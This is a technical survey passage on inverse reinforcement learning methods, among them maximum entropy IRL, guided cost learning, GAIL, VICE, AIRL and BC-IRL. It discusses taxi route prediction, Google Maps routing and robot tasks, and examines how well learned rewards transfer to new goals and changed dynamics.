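The model now averages the reward over chance outcomes before taking the exponential. The shortcut's weight becomes e⁻⁴, about 0.018, and the predicted share of trips that use it drops to about 2%. The gradient is still the expert's feature counts minus the model's. When outcomes are deterministic, the two versions give the same answer.

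The uncorrected version can learn a reward that fails when the dynamics change. Suppose a cautious expert takes the shortcut on 2% of trips. Under the approximation, if a successful trip is worth 2, the predicted rate is about 79%, however bad a crash would be. The learner can match the expert's 2% rate only by assigning a successful trip a value of about −3. If the shortcut later becomes safe, an agent with this reward will still avoid it, although the expert would usually take it.

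Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested the causal method on a simulated helicopter, using five flawed attempts at hovering, each 100 steps long. A controller optimised for the learned cost function did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost function. Maximum margin planning, a 2006 method that searches for a reward under which the expert scores clearly higher than every alternative, did badly because no cost function made the flawed flights optimal. The result is good evidence for allowing for mistakes in demonstrations. It is weaker evidence for the causal correction, because the comparison left out the 2008 version, and it doesn't test new tasks, because expert and learner both had to hover.

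### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues designed the 2008 method to predict drivers' routes. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They split the data into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and the other 7,403 for testing. The road map had over 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible moves between them. Twenty-two features described the road's type, speed and number of lanes, and the kinds of turn. The method used one set of weights for all drivers and destinations.

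For each test trip, the models received the start and the destination and had to predict the route between them.

| Model | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips matched for at least 90% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, from road speeds | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Probabilities for each action, most likely path | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Probabilities for each action, lowest-cost path | 77.7% | 50.8% |
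| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy IRL did significantly better than every alternative, but it beat the closest one by only about one percentage point of distance and two of trips. The larger improvement came from learning drivers' preferences at all, instead of assuming they want the fastest route.

In the companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues trained on 80% of the trips and added features for traffic, the time of day and each individual road segment. The distance shared with the driver's route rose to 82.6%, compared with 72.5% for the fastest route. They also tested a Markov model, which learns no reward and only counts the turns that drivers took, and its best score was 62.5%.

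A separate test, on 55,725 decisions at junctions, shows why counting turns does badly. The Markov model predicted 85.8% of turns correctly when it pooled all destinations. To account for the destination, the researchers divided the map into four million cells and had the model count only earlier trips to the same cell. This left few or no examples for most decisions, and accuracy fell to 59.3%, not far above the 46.4% from random guessing. The maximum entropy model used the exact destination and predicted 91.0% correctly, or 93.2% when it also used traffic and time of day.

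### New destinations without new demonstrations

Each destination defines a slightly different decision process, in which the trip ends on arrival with no further penalty. Ziebart and colleagues assume that the weights on road features are the same for every destination. The reward then combines these weights, learned from the demonstrations, with a destination that somebody supplies. The same division would help in the three-cell example, where Ng and Russell's method could not use an expert's walk to cell 3 to learn the task "reach cell 1". If the learner knows that cell 3 was the destination, the direct walk there suggests that each step carries a penalty. A planner can apply the same penalty to a walk to cell 1.

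The taxi result is an exception to the claim that IRL needs new demonstrations for each new task. The ReWiND paper names maximum entropy IRL when it makes that claim, and a drive to a new address is an unseen task in the paper's sense because it requires a new sequence of actions. The taxi study is an imperfect test, because the researchers split their data by trip and gave no separate score for destinations missing from the training set. But the poor performance of the Markov model with four million cells suggests that many test trips resembled few trips in the training set.

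The exception depends on two conditions. First, somebody must be able to state the new goal in a form the planner accepts, such as a point on the map. Even a partial trip may be enough to supply the goal. Using the shared weights and Bayes' rule, Ziebart and colleagues could estimate a driver's destination with an average error of 6.7 kilometres after 10% of the trip and 3.3 kilometres after 90%. Second, the preferences must stay the same. Someone who wanted the most scenic route would need different weights, and none of the 22 features describes scenery. Abbeel and Ng's five driving styles differed in their preferences, and each needed its own demonstration.

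### The same idea in Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues applied this approach to a road network of about 200 million states in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2024, first released in 2023). They trained on 110 million trips from a two-week period. Separating roads from destinations matters even more at this scale. A table of rewards needs one entry for each move on each road segment. A table of actions needs that many entries for every destination, so it would be about 200 million times as large. Google can calculate the rewards once, store them, and use a fast search to find the best route for each request.

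Training was the difficult part, because every update of the reward requires planning routes again. The researchers divided the world into regions with a separate reward model for each, and compressed the road graph, which made training 2.7 times as fast in their tests. They also developed Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, an algorithm that treats the driver's choices as noisy for the next H steps, as in maximum entropy IRL, and assumes the driver takes the best route after that. It is equivalent to maximum entropy IRL when H is unlimited, to Bayesian IRL when H = 1, and to maximum margin planning when H = 0. Setting H = 10 gave the best results and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL.

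In *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) measured how often the suggested route exactly matched the driver's. The baseline used predicted travel times plus hand-tuned penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters the gain was 24.1%, though the data for these was not worldwide. They also report improvements for users in live experiments, but give no figures. All the recorded drivers had the app's navigation running, so some were presumably following its suggestions. If so, the comparison probably favoured the old system and understated the gain.

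The reward model mattered much more than the algorithm. In nine test cities, the baseline matched 42.7% of car trips. Maximum entropy IRL matched 45.2% with a weighted sum of road features, and 50.1% with a neural network and a separate number for each road segment. The new algorithm raised this only to 50.3%. The final model has 360 million parameters, nearly all of them numbers for individual segments.

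Learned rewards can correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour. Drivers regularly used the road anyway, so the model learned a high reward for the gated segment. That correction improves routes to every destination beyond the gate, including ones nobody had driven to before, but it provides no information about a gate in another city.

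The Google study gives much less support for doing without new demonstrations in a new city. When Barnes and colleagues applied a reward model trained in one region to the roads of another, its accuracy dropped. They considered training a model in a small area and using it worldwide, but rejected the idea because the values learned for individual road segments would not exist outside that area, and the regional test suggested that the rest of the model would also generalise poorly. They also built separate sets of demonstrations for cars and for two-wheelers, whose riders may judge the same roads differently from drivers.

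## Neural-network rewards trained against a policy, 2016 to 2018

When Ziebart and colleagues modeled taxi drivers, they had 22 features of roads and turns that someone had already chosen, and a road map that let them recalculate the model's routes after every change to the weights. A robot arm usually has no equivalent of either, and Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) set out to do without them in *Guided Cost Learning*.

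Hand-made features can be very specific. Finn and colleagues list earlier systems, including one that learned table tennis from features such as the ball's distance from the opponent's elbow, and another that learned a ball-in-a-cup game from a feature that indicated success. Such features already contain much of what reward learning is supposed to discover, and a different task needs different features.

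The other obstacle is computation. Most earlier methods had to solve a whole control problem after every small adjustment to the reward, which required knowing the dynamics. Nobody knows the dynamics of a seven-joint arm pushing against objects of unknown weight and friction, and finding a good policy for such an arm is hard even for one reward.

### Guided cost learning

Finn and colleagues replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network, a flexible function with thousands of adjustable numbers. It takes the robot's state and action and returns a cost rather than a reward. As in the maximum entropy model, the probability of a path τ is proportional to exp(−c(τ)), where c(τ) is the total cost along the path. Training minimises

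L = (average cost of the demonstrations) + log Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−c(τ)) over all possible paths.

Without the second term, the network could reduce the loss for ever by lowering the cost of every path. With it, the network has to make the demonstrations cheap relative to everything else the robot might do. On a road map one can calculate Z exactly, but for a robot arm one has to estimate it from M sampled paths:

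Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−c(τ_j)) / q(τ_j),

where q(τ_j) is the probability with which the sampling policy produces path τ_j. Dividing by q is called importance weighting, and it corrects for the fact that the policy produces some paths more often than others.

The choice of sampling policy matters a great deal. Suppose there are 100 possible paths, one with a cost of 0 and 99 with a cost of 5, so that Z is 1.67. Ten paths drawn at random will miss the cheap one nine times out of ten, and the estimate will then be 0.67. If they include it once, the estimate will be 10.6. A policy that takes the cheap path 60% of the time and spreads the rest evenly gives 1.67 from every single sample. The best sampling policy is therefore one that already does well under the cost, but nobody has such a policy before learning the cost. Guided cost learning improves the two together:

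1. Start with a random policy, or one that roughly follows the average demonstration.
2. Run it a few times and add the results to the stock of earlier attempts.
3. Adjust the network so that the demonstrations become cheaper and the robot's own attempts dearer, with the most weight on attempts that look cheap for how often the policy produces them.
4. Improve the policy slightly under the new cost, using a simple model of the dynamics fitted to the latest attempts.
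5. Return to step 2.

Each round uses the robot's attempts to adjust both the cost and the policy a little, so the procedure does not solve a control problem from scratch for each candidate cost.

A flexible network can also fit the demonstrations in useless ways, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties. One discourages abrupt changes in how fast the cost rises or falls along a path. The other encourages the cost to fall steadily during a demonstration, assuming that the expert is always getting closer to the goal.

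They first tested the method in simulation, on steering around obstacles, reaching with a three-joint arm, and pushing a peg into a hole 10 centimetres deep with a seven-joint arm. Each task had 20 to 40 demonstrations from a computer expert with access to the true cost. Two earlier methods that also estimate Z from samples generally did worse, and extra samples didn't help them much, because the samples all came from the same fixed policy.

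For the tests on a real PR2 robot, people gave 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm by hand. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a slot of a dish rack. The researchers had tried to write a cost function for this themselves, but the resulting behaviour cracked a plate. In the other task, the robot had to pour almonds from one cup into another. The researchers measured success at pouring as the share of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup.

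| Task | Earlier sampling method | Guided cost learning, policy trained together with the cost | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

Pouring required a neural network, since a simpler cost without one scored 0%. The last column shows how well the learned cost could be reused after a mild change of scene, with the plate's slot or the cup in a new position. For pouring, a policy trained on the finished cost did poorly, but success rose to 84.7% when the researchers ran the whole procedure again at the new position. This took 75 attempts for one cup position and 130 for another, and needed no new demonstrations because the old ones were still available. Finn and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations cover only a small part of the possible variation, and that attempts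 at the new position help the network learn what separates success from failure there.

The plate task may have transferred better because the network received the gripper's position relative to the target slot. This in effect gave it the goal's location, as the taxi model was given the destination. In the pouring task, the network had to infer the cup's position from camera features. It may also have helped that the new slot in the plate task lay between slots that people had demonstrated.

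Finn and colleagues conclude that on complex tasks the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations "only locally", and that one can keep the policy and discard the cost. This is sensible for a single task, such as getting almonds into a cup, but it gives up the main reason for preferring IRL to copying, which was that the learned reward would be useful elsewhere.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

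In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned the need to learn a cost when the aim is to imitate. Their method, GAIL, uses occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted number of times it visits each state and takes each action there, and it is different for every policy. Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations are an occupancy measure if each state-action pair has its own feature.

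Ho and Ermon proved that learning a cost by maximum causal entropy IRL and then training a policy on it is equivalent to searching for a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The restrictions on the cost determine what "close" means. With no restrictions, the two occupancy measures have to match exactly, which is unhelpful when there are few recordings because the learner could never do anything the recordings leave out. If the cost has to be a weighted sum of features, the result is a version of Abbeel and Ng's method and, like the original, depends on well-chosen features.

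GAIL measures closeness by how well a classifier can tell the two policies apart. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced for producing images and other data. They compare the two networks involved to counterfeiters and police, each of which improves in response to the other. In GAIL the learner's policy is the counterfeiter and the expert's recordings are the genuine currency. The classifier, or discriminator, gives each pair of state and action a number D(s, a) between 0 and 1, high if the pair looks like the learner's and low if it looks like the expert's. The full objective is

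min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π),

where H(π) is the policy's causal entropy and λ sets how much randomness is worth. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all but one of their tasks.

Each round of training runs the current policy to collect new data, updates the discriminator to better separate these data from the expert's, and then updates the policy by reinforcement learning with −log D(s, a) as the reward. Limiting the size of each policy update keeps noise in the data from pushing the policy far in the wrong direction. The method requires no hand-made features or model of the dynamics.

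Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to running with a humanoid body that has 376 observed quantities and 17 controls. The experts were policies trained on each task's true reward, and each recording contained about 50 state-action pairs. GAIL received 1 to 10 recordings for the three simplest tasks, 4 to 25 for most of the others, and 80 to 240 for the humanoid. The scores below are for the smallest set of recordings on each of the six harder tasks, and higher is better.

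| Task | Recordings | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah (running) | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker (two legs) | 4 | 32 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant (four legs) | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (arm) | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |

Four recordings contain about 200 state-action pairs, which is very little data for learning to run. The exception is Reacher, where cloning did well but GAIL scored below a random policy's −43.2 and needed more recordings to become competitive.

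Although GAIL needed few demonstrations, it used 25 million steps of interaction on each of the four middle-sized running tasks and 75 million on the humanoid. Ho and Ermon say this is comparable to what the experts needed to learn from the true reward. Every learner practised the task that its expert had demonstrated, so the experiments are strong evidence that GAIL reduces the number of demonstrations needed for a given task, but they provide no evidence about new tasks.

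### Why a finished discriminator is not a reward

GAIL gives its learner a reward throughout training, so one might hope to save the discriminator and use it to train another agent. A result by Goodfellow and colleagues explains why this fails. Take one pair of state and action, which the learner visits with frequency a and the expert with frequency b. The pair contributes a log D + b log(1 − D) to the discriminator's objective. Setting the derivative, a/D − b/(1 − D), to zero gives

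D = a / (a + b).

The best discriminator therefore depends on both the learner and the expert. When the learner matches the expert, a equals b and D is one half everywhere.

The three-cell world shows what happens to the reward. The expert always moves right from cell 1, and the learner starts by moving left or right at random. For simplicity, the discriminator in this example takes only the cell as input.

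| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's discounted visits | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Random learner's discounted visits | 4.4 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Best discriminator, D | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Learner's reward, −log D | 0.21 | 0.25 | 1.43 |
| Reward once the learner matches the expert | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

At first the reward correctly leads the learner towards cell 3. By the end of training the reward is 0.69 in every cell, so a new agent trained on it would have no reason to move right rather than left. In tasks that can end early, an agent does learn to keep going from a constant positive reward, but it learns this whatever the task is.

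Saving an earlier discriminator does not reliably solve the problem. The early one in the table would work, but only because of the learner it was trained against. If that learner had started by always moving left, it would never have visited cells 2 and 3, and the discriminator would have rated both as certain signs of the expert. An agent that stepped back and forth between them would then score as well as one that went to cell 3 and stayed. Real discriminators never reach the exact optimum, so a saved one will not be perfectly flat, but its remaining variation mostly reflects the last differences between one learner and one expert. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the best discriminator is undefined in places that neither of them visited. A new task may well take the agent to such places.

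Ho and Ermon never claimed that GAIL learns a reusable reward. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out that they deliberately skip the step of learning one and so do not analyze it. The ReWiND paper lists GAIL among the methods that need new demonstrations to reward unseen tasks, which is clearly right for GAIL. The first agent's discriminator is no use even to another agent learning the same task. In *FMP*, Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) describe the same limitation in recent work on humanoid robots, where a discriminator of this kind rewards natural movement and a separate reward defines the task. Because the discriminator trains alongside the policy, researchers have to retrain it for every policy and keep all the motion recordings available.

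The argument applies to a discriminator that can take any form. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that a small change avoids it. They build the learner's own probability q(τ) into the discriminator, which now gives the probability that a path is the expert's:

D(τ) = (exp(−c(τ))/Z) / (exp(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ)).

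Only the cost c and the number Z are learned. The driver in the earlier example uses route A on 80% of trips and route B on 20%. When the learner does the same, D is one half for both routes, which requires exp(−c)/Z to equal 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The cost of B is therefore higher than that of A by ln 4, or about 1.39. The learned cost still reflects the driver's preference for A, even though the discriminator can no longer distinguish the driver's trips from the learner's. Finn, Christiano and colleagues proved that training this discriminator is equivalent to guided cost learning, but they ran no experiments. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced the first practical version, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

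### Showing the result instead of the task

A person who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to show what the finished result looks like. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) learn a reward from examples of finished results in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE). They treat success as an event e that either has or hasn't happened in a given state, and use the log probability that it has, log p(e = 1 | s, a), as the reward.

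In this framework, ordinary IRL assumes that the expert acts correctly at every moment, so it needs a recording of the whole task. VICE can also require the event to happen at one particular time, or at least once, and then needs only examples of states in which the event has happened. The choice also affects behaviour. A simulated runner that had to reach a target came within 0.97 of it on average when success was required at least once, compared with 2.01 when success was required at every step.

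A classifier trained in advance on pictures of success and failure can be a poor reward, because reinforcement learning tends to find states unlike any in the training data that the classifier wrongly rates as successes. VICE corrects these errors by continuing to train the classifier during practice, using the states the policy visits as examples of failure. Its discriminator also includes the policy's action probabilities, so the success probability can remain informative after training converges.

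Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks and measured the final distance to the goal. They compared it with a fixed classifier and with ordinary reinforcement learning that received a reward of 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

| Task | Examples of success | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, seen from above | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
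| Ant crawling to a point 3 metres away | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing a cylinder | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

These figures are for the version of VICE whose objective is success at every step. VICE did better than the true signal on the two harder tasks, probably because the true signal gives no reward until the agent happens to reach the goal, while a learned probability can rise as the agent approaches. Results varied a lot between runs on the ant and the maze, so the smaller differences on those tasks are weak evidence.

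VICE still needs hundreds or thousands of examples of success for each task, and each example has to include an action as well as a state, so a photograph of the finished task is not enough. Singh, Yang and colleagues made the approach practical on a real robot in a follow-up, *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019). They filled in the missing actions from the learner's own policy. At regular intervals, the robot also shows a person the recent image that the classifier rates most likely to be a success, and the person's yes or no catches the mistakes that a policy would otherwise exploit.

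The robot learned to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf, using 80 images of success, 25 to 75 answers to its questions, and one to four hours of practice per task. It succeeded in all ten trials of each task. Without the questions, its success rates were 0%, 100% and 60%, respectively, and with a fixed classifier it failed at all three. The shelf had more than one free slot, and the robot usually chose the nearest. A single picture of the goal would have sent it to the same slot every time, but a set of examples can show that several slots are acceptable.

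### The data a new task still needs

| Method | Data from a person or expert, for each task | Practice, for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Guided cost learning, real robot | 20 to 30 demonstrations | 75 to 130 attempts per target position |
| GAIL | 1 to 240 short recordings | 1.5 to 75 million steps |
| VICE | 500 to 10,000 examples of success | Millions of steps |
| VICE with questions, real robot | 80 images and 25 to 75 answers | 1 to 4 hours |

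All four methods remove most of the work of designing features, although guided cost learning still took its camera features for pouring from a separate network trained on images from the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues report that learning a cost directly from pixels failed because too many costs fitted the demonstrations. The two versions of VICE also remove the need for demonstrations, though these are often still the easiest source of goal images. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) takes its examples of success from the last few states of recorded demonstrations. It uses VICE rather than GAIL because a person steering a robot by remote control moves it differently from how a trained policy would, and VICE lets the policy reach the same result in another way.

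These methods still need new examples for each task because their networks, like the classical reward functions, don't take the goal as an input. A classifier trained on mugs and coasters can't reward a robot for putting a book on a shelf. At the rate Singh and colleagues report, people would have to supply 8,000 images and several thousand answers to train a robot on a hundred household tasks.

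## Rewards meant to survive a change of dynamics, from 2017

A learned reward should transfer most easily when only the dynamics change, because the goal is still the one the expert demonstrated. Whether it does transfer depends on what the learner has stored. The main risk is potential shaping, which researchers first studied as a way to speed up learning.

### Adding a potential to a reward

Designers often add small bonuses to a reward to guide an agent, and the bonuses can backfire. In the three-cell world, an agent with a large enough bonus for each step to the right, and no penalty for steps to the left, would do best to walk back and forth for ever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" in such schemes to bonuses that don't come from a potential. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and the bonus for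 moving from s to s' is

γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

A step back now costs about as much as the step forward earned. Over a whole run nearly everything cancels:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

The remainder depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same under any dynamics. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the decision process.

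This is convenient for a designer but a problem for IRL. An expert who is optimal for the original reward is also optimal for every shaped version, so the demonstrations can't show which version the expert had in mind.

### Swapping the buttons

Suppose the agent in the three-cell world has two buttons labelled "right" and "left". The discount factor is 0.9 and the true reward is (0, 0, 1). A learner given demonstrations of the expert walking right returns a reward shaped by the potential (0, 10, 20) and stores it as one number for each pair of cell and button.

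| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Potential Φ | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Learned reward for "right" | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| Learned reward for "left" | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The 9, for example, is the true reward of 0, plus 0.9 × 10 for arriving in cell 2, minus 0 for leaving cell 1. These rewards give the correct policy, even though the only negative one for "right" is in the goal cell. Pressing "right" is best in every cell, and from cell 1 it is worth 9 + 0.9 × 8 − 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, the same as under the true reward.

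Now somebody swaps the wires, so that "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right. The goal is still cell 3, and an agent with the true reward would soon learn to press "left". The learned reward still gives 9 for pressing "right" in cell 1, where the agent now bumps into the wall and stays put. It can collect 9 at every step, for a total of 90, while moving to cell 2 and coming back is worth only 80.1. So the agent stays in cell 1 pressing "right", and an agent that starts in cell 3 will leave the goal to get there.

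The problem comes from the reward of 9, which is based on where the button used to lead, and not from the potential itself. If the learner had stored the potential and calculated the bonus from the cell the agent actually enters, bumping into the wall would earn nothing, and the best policy would again lead to cell 3.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine designed AIRL for this situation, in which the reward function stays the same and the dynamics change. They started from the discriminator of Finn, Christiano and colleagues, which contains the learner's own probabilities. It judged whole paths, which made training too noisy, so Fu and colleagues applied it to single steps:

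D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)).

When the learner matches the expert, D is one half everywhere, so f(s, a) must equal the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking action a. This is the action's advantage, which measures how good the action is compared with the alternatives in the same state. For an almost perfect expert in the three-cell world, the advantage of "right" is about 0 in every cell, and that of "left" is −0.81, −1.71 and −0.9. After the swap, an agent with this reward would keep pressing "right" and end up against the wrong wall, because it has learned to copy the expert's button presses.

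AIRL avoids this by splitting f into two networks:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

Here g is the reward and h is a potential that can absorb shaping that would otherwise end up in g. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy, as in GAIL, but the discriminator's updates train g and h together. The policy's reward also differs from GAIL's: it is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s). After training, one discards h and keeps g. In the three-cell world, g should be (0, 0, 1) plus a constant, and h should be roughly the value of each cell, (8.1, 9, 10), plus another constant.

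### When a reward depends only on the state

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics in the set. The reward for the buttons is not disentangled if the set includes the swapped wires. Their main theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. If the learned reward also depends only on the state and produces the expert's policy in the original environment, it equals the true reward up to a constant and is disentangled for all dynamics.

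The theorem requires all states in the original environment to be linked, a condition Fu and colleagues call decomposability. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The three cells satisfy the condition because an agent in cell 1 can stay or move to cell 2, and an agent in cell 2 can move to cell 1 or cell 3.

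A small change to the walls shows why the condition matters. If the walls bounce, an agent in cell 1 or cell 3 always lands in cell 2, whichever button it presses, so cell 2 is linked to neither of the others. The rewards (9, −10, 10) and (0, 0, 1) then lead to exactly the same behaviour, because the agent has to spend every second step in cell 2 whatever it does. If the walls later stop bouncing, an agent in cell 1 with the first reward will stay there for a total of 90, because crossing to cell 3 is worth only 81. An agent with the second reward will cross, even though both rewards depend only on the state.

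The theorem is also consistent with the earlier example, in which the rewards (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 10) and (0, −1, 1) all fitted an expert who always walks right but led to different behaviour once somebody built a wall, because it assumes the learner knows more about the expert. Fu and colleagues use the maximum entropy model, in which the learner can infer how much worse each inferior action is from how often the expert takes it. The learner can't infer this from an expert who never makes a mistake, and can infer little from a handful of recordings, so the guarantee is weaker in practice than it looks.

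Fu and colleagues also claim the converse, that only a state-only reward can be disentangled for all dynamics. This is too strong, because a shaping bonus calculated from the state the agent actually enters is not state-only but is still safe. Their proof swaps the effects of two actions, much as in the button example, and it does show that a reward tied to the action is risky.

### A moved wall and a disabled ant

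In a first test, on random environments with 16 states and four actions, the state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. An agent trained on that reward under new dynamics performed optimally. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered the advantage instead, and an agent trained on the advantage under new dynamics did only slightly better than chance.

Fu and colleagues then ran two harder tests. In the first, a point has to reach a goal in a small maze. During the demonstrations it has to pass a wall on the left, but afterwards the wall moves and only the right side is open. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learns to run, then has to run with its two front legs shrunk and disabled. In both cases they trained a new policy in the changed environment with the old reward and no new demonstrations. The scores are averages over five runs, and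 higher is better.

| Method | Reward depends on | Moved wall | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-based adversarial version of guided cost learning | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Path-based adversarial version of guided cost learning | State only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, old policy without further training | (no reward) | −29.9 | −58.8 |
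| Training on the true reward | | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The comparison within AIRL is the most informative, because the two versions differ only in what g may depend on. When g could depend on the action, the learned reward encouraged the point to take its old path, now blocked by the wall. When it could not, the point did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, and the ant learned to turn round and crawl forwards on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. Fu and colleagues describe such behaviour as optimal or near-optimal. That fits the maze result, but the ant reached only 41% of the score of an ant trained on the true reward.

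The other rows are weaker evidence about transfer, because the path-based method had already done badly on most tasks without any change of dynamics, and the GAIL policy was not trained in the new environment.

The maze result contradicts a broad reading of the ReWiND paper's claim, which covers AIRL. Going round the other side of a wall requires a new sequence of actions, which is enough to make a task unseen in that paper's sense. AIRL did this without new demonstrations. However, Fu and colleagues did not test a new goal.

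Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance. On the half-cheetah, a running task whose dynamics did not change, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward based on states and actions, but only 892 with one based on states alone. A state-only reward cannot directly favor certain actions, such as those that use little force.

Later researchers had trouble reproducing AIRL's performance. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, reimplemented it with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm and found that it did poorly even after extensive tuning, as two other groups had also found. Fu and colleagues had noticed that a reward can "forget" what it taught earlier policies, which makes it hard to train a new agent from scratch. They partly countered this by training the discriminator on steps from the previous 20 rounds. Ni and colleagues instead adjust a state-only reward directly, so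 that an agent trained on it visits each state about as often as the expert does. Their method needs no separate network for the potential.

### Rewards that fit only the demonstrated states

A reward can also fail when the dynamics stay the same but the agent starts somewhere new. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *BC-IRL* with a task in which a point has to reach the centre of a square. They gave each method four demonstrations, one from each corner. AIRL learned a reward that was high along the four demonstrated paths, which form an X, and uniformly low elsewhere. That reward is enough to imitate the expert, but it gives an agent that starts between the arms of the X no indication of which way to go.

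Szot and colleagues blame the maximum entropy objective, which raises the reward of demonstrated states relative to those the learner visits. Their own method, BC-IRL, judges a reward by the policy it produces:

1. Run the current policy and score the states it visits with the current reward.
2. Improve the policy a little on those scores.
3. In the demonstrated states, measure the squared difference between the improved policy's actions and the expert's.
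4. Calculate how a small change in the reward would have altered the improvement in step 2, and change the reward so as to reduce the difference.

In symbols, the learner adjusts the reward's parameters ψ to minimise the average of

(π_θ(ψ)(s) − a)², where θ(ψ) = θ_old + α × (the policy gradient under the reward R_ψ).

The pairs (s, a) come from the expert, α is the size of the policy update, and the policy gradient is the direction that moves the policy's parameters θ towards more reward. The comparison in step 3 is the same as in behavioural cloning, hence the "BC" in the name, but here it changes only the reward. Because the policy explores while it learns, the reward has to give useful guidance in states that the expert never visited.

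For the point, BC-IRL learned a reward that increases steadily towards the centre from every direction. Szot and colleagues then trained new policies from scratch on each finished reward. The figures are average squared distances from the goal at the end of a run.

| Method | Policy trained with the reward | New policy, old starting points | New policy, new starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
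| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, computed exactly | (none) | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Guided cost learning trained a policy that reached the goal, but the reward it learned was useless for training a new policy, even from the same starting points. AIRL's reward was not as bad as the table suggests. With three times as much training, a new policy found the X and finished at 0.08, so the reward was highest in about the right place but gave little help in finding it. The results come from three runs per method and vary widely. On a harder version with an obstacle, BC-IRL scored 0.79 and exact maximum entropy IRL 0.83, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

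The results were clearer for a simulated robot arm, which had to bring its gripper within 10 centimetres of a target. One hundred demonstrations covered targets in a cube 20 centimetres wide. Szot and colleagues then drew targets from larger cubes.

| Success rate by size of cube | 25 cm | 40 cm | 55 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy trained on the BC-IRL reward | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| New policy trained on the AIRL reward | 96% | 94% | 34% |
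| GAIL policy, no further training | 88% | 58% | 37% |
| Behavioural cloning, no further training | 86% | 56% | 35% |

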